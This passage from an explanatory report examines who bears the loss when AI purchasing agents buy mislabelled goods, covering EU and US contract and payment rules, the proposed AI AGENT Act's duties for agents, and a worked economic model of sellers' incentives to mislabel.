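A supplier that used a false heading to attract agents would probably meet the second condition, but the supplier with an honest heading would not unless it had seen the office's definition. The first condition could be a problem even when the label was false, because a supplier might argue that anyone who lets software buy by category should expect some wrong purchases.

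In the European Union, national law governs most questions about whether a contract is valid, and it can divide the loss differently. In Germany, a party can cancel a contract because of certain mistakes but must generally compensate the other side for losses from relying on the contract, unless the other side knew or should have known of the mistake. An office that misread an honest heading might therefore be able to cancel and pay the supplier's wasted costs. US law does not usually offer this middle course. EU consumers also have 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases without giving a reason, but a business such as the office does not have this right.

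*A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) proposes adding to EU contract law a "traffic light" system, in which the authorisation an agent needs depends on the operational risk of the task, and a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent.

Under the traffic-light system, somebody would have to classify each task. If a purchase counted as green because the seller had called it routine, the seller would again be deciding how much supervision the agent received. The list of forbidden acts should be harder to manipulate, because legislators would define its entries, but a seller could still describe a contract so that it appeared to fall outside the list.

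### Payment disputes

A bank can treat a payment as authorised even when the buyer has the right to cancel the purchase. Goodwin sets out different rules for different ways of paying:

| Payment | Main rule | If the agent exceeded its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic transfer from a consumer's account | Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E | The law presumes that the payment was authorised if the consumer gave the agent the credentials |
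| Consumer credit card | Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z | Actual, implied or apparent authority is enough, but the consumer can dispute goods that were not accepted or not delivered as agreed |
| Wire transfer or commercial payment order | UCC Article 4A | The payment generally stands if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith |

A consumer who pays for the subscription by debit card will have trouble recovering the money from the bank, because the bank can say that the consumer gave the agent the card details and never told the bank that the agent's permission had ended.

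A credit card offers the consumer a better route, but the category error fits it awkwardly because the supplier delivered exactly the software described in the title and only the heading was wrong. The consumer would have to argue that the heading was part of what the parties agreed. Goodwin warns merchants about the opposite problem, that a consumer who simply dislikes the agent's choice has a reason to call it a failure of acceptance or delivery.

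When a card dispute succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss through a *chargeback*, which reverses the payment. This works well when the merchant chose the wrong label, because the party that could have prevented the error pays for it. It works less well when someone else chose the label, such as a marketplace that filed a small seller's software under office supplies, because the chargeback might still fall on the seller. Goodwin notes that large merchants can shift this risk to the agent's platform by contract, while smaller ones are less likely to have the bargaining power.

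Merchants also have little evidence suited to these disputes. FBT Gibbons says they usually defend themselves by showing an authenticated session, a confirmed payment and a delivered product. A merchant can show all three even when a genuine agent has exceeded its instructions. The firm expects that if nobody can reconstruct how an instruction became an order, the party best placed to do so may bear the consequences.

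According to Goodwin, Visa now requires agentic payment providers to register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that reflect the user's limits, and keep records. Following these rules should protect a provider from network fines but not from a customer's claim that the agent exceeded its authority. Goodwin advises providers to specify merchant or category restrictions precisely. For the office, that would mean specifying whose definition of "office supplies" applied.

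### The AI AGENT Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a bill numbered S. 5051, would give AI agents that act for users a set of legal duties. Senator Mark Warner, its only listed sponsor, introduced it on 21 July 2026. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where it was still pending in late November. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

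The bill's main purpose is to promote competition. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill would require large online platforms to admit outside agents on the same terms as users. Providers of these agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, which could remove providers that broke the rules.

The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft released in June, sets out the duties in detail. It calls the software a "custodial user agent" and applies to platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month. Under the draft, such an agent would have to:

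- avoid actions that benefit it at the user's expense, cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or conflict with the user's directions or reasonable expectations;
- act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person;
- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request;
- pass authority to another company's agent only with the user's express, specific and revocable permission, and only if that agent has the same duties.

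Users could not waive these duties. The draft also directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to find or develop standards, including ones for credentials that limit an agent's scope, immediate revocation, and records that others can audit.

Neither the draft nor Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the introduced bill contains a rule on who assigns product or merchant categories or what happens when a category is wrong. The closest provision in the draft lets the FTC set the scope of an agent's access in particular commercial settings. The FTC could perhaps use this power to require confirmation before an agent starts a subscription, however the seller labels it.

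The general duties could still affect how agents treat labels. An ordinarily prudent person would probably notice that a $900 software subscription was out of place among the paper clips. An agent that bought it because the heading matched might therefore breach the duty of care, even though it had followed its instruction literally. The ban on self-dealing could also matter, because a provider that earned a commission on the subscription would have a reason to accept the supplier's heading without much scrutiny. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) suggests that providers could earn money from affiliate links as long as they did not put their own interests ahead of the user's.

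Even if these duties were breached, the office might not get its $900 back. The draft relies on the FTC for enforcement and lets users file complaints, but it gives them no right to sue for damages. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the draft does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share losses from unauthorised acts. The draft would create a working group on agents' actions that result from "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake". The group would propose ways to prevent harm to businesses and the government, but the description of its task does not mention harm to users.

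### When mislabelling pays

Since few buyers will sue over one purchase, the rules matter mainly for their effect on sellers' choices. Suppose a false label earns a seller an extra $40 on a sale, and detection costs it $500, counting the refund and every other consequence. If p is the chance of detection, the seller's expected profit from the false label is

40 − 500p

The expected gain from mislabelling is positive while p, the probability of detection, is below 40/500, or 8%. In general, mislabelling is profitable while p is less than the gain divided by the cost of being detected.

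Suppose the chance of detection starts at 5%. The next table compares three changes, each introduced separately. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | Chance of detection | Cost if detected | Mislabelling pays below | Expected profit per false sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | $500 | 8.0% | $15.00 |
| A warranty adds $400 in compensation | 5% | $900 | 4.4% | −$5.00 |
| Easier chargebacks, with a $25 fee | 9% | $525 | 7.6% | −$7.25 |
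| Random audits of 5% of sales | 9.75% | $500 | 8.0% | −$8.75 |

A *warranty* here is the seller's contractual promise that the label is correct. It raises the cost of being caught but doesn't help anyone notice the error. Chargebacks work mainly by making it worthwhile for buyers to complain. Goodwin points out that merchants with many chargebacks also risk penalties or the loss of their card-processing account. If each dispute raised the chance of losing an account worth $100,000 by half a percentage point, it would cost the seller another $500 on average. That would bring the total cost of being caught to $1,000, and mislabelling would pay only while the chance of detection was below 4%.

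The audit row assumes that auditors find every false label they examine and that their checks are independent of buyers' complaints. The chance that a false label escapes both is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, which leaves a 9.75% chance of detection. In practice, auditors would do better to concentrate on expensive products under headings that agents are allowed to buy from.

These sums assume that the seller pays for each false sale that somebody detects. They no longer hold if the seller pays a single penalty for a listing that has produced many sales. Thirteen sales at $40 each earn $520, so a flat penalty of $500 would not deter the seller even if detection were certain. AI agents make this problem more serious, because one false heading can attract identical orders from thousands of them before anyone complains. Requiring the seller to refund every affected buyer avoids the problem, because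 the total grows with the number of sales.

None of the three changes has much effect on an honest label from a different taxonomy if auditors and courts judge it by the supplier's own definition. A warranty that the product meets the *buyer's* definition could cover this case. The supplier would then have a reason to read that definition and could charge for the risk. If one order in 50 failed to match and each failure cost the supplier $100, the warranty would add an average of about $2 to the cost of an order.

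### When liability blocks good orders

The same arithmetic can discourage an honest supplier. Suppose the supplier makes $40 on an order but is unsure whether the product fits the buyer's category. If a wrong guess always costs it $500, it should refuse any order with more than an 8% chance of being wrong.

Another order has a 10% chance of being wrong. The buyer gains $30 if the product is right and loses $100 if it is wrong, so its expected gain is 0.9 × $30 − 0.1 × $100 = $17. The supplier would earn $40 before any liability, so their combined expected gain is $57. But the supplier refuses the order because its expected liability is $50, which is more than it would earn.

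If the supplier owed only the buyer's actual loss of $100, its expected liability would fall to $10 and it would accept the order. But the same $100 would do little to deter a dishonest seller, because mislabelling would be profitable until the chance of detection reached 40%. This is a reason to reserve heavy penalties for labels the seller knew were false and to limit liability for honest errors to the buyer's loss. Liability would then depend more on what the seller knew, which is hard to prove when software chose the label.

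The labeller controls the label and often profits from the sale, which is a good reason to make it pay. But a supplier that has never seen an office's instructions to its agent cannot know that "office supplies" was meant to exclude software. If suppliers always paid for such mismatches, offices would have less reason to write careful instructions, and some would send back anything they regretted buying. Suppliers might then refuse orders from AI agents for all but their plainest products.

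Putting the loss on the agent's provider creates a similar difficulty. The provider could protect itself by asking the user to approve the terms of every purchase. Goodwin considers this the more effective way to reduce the risk but acknowledges it would make the product less attractive.
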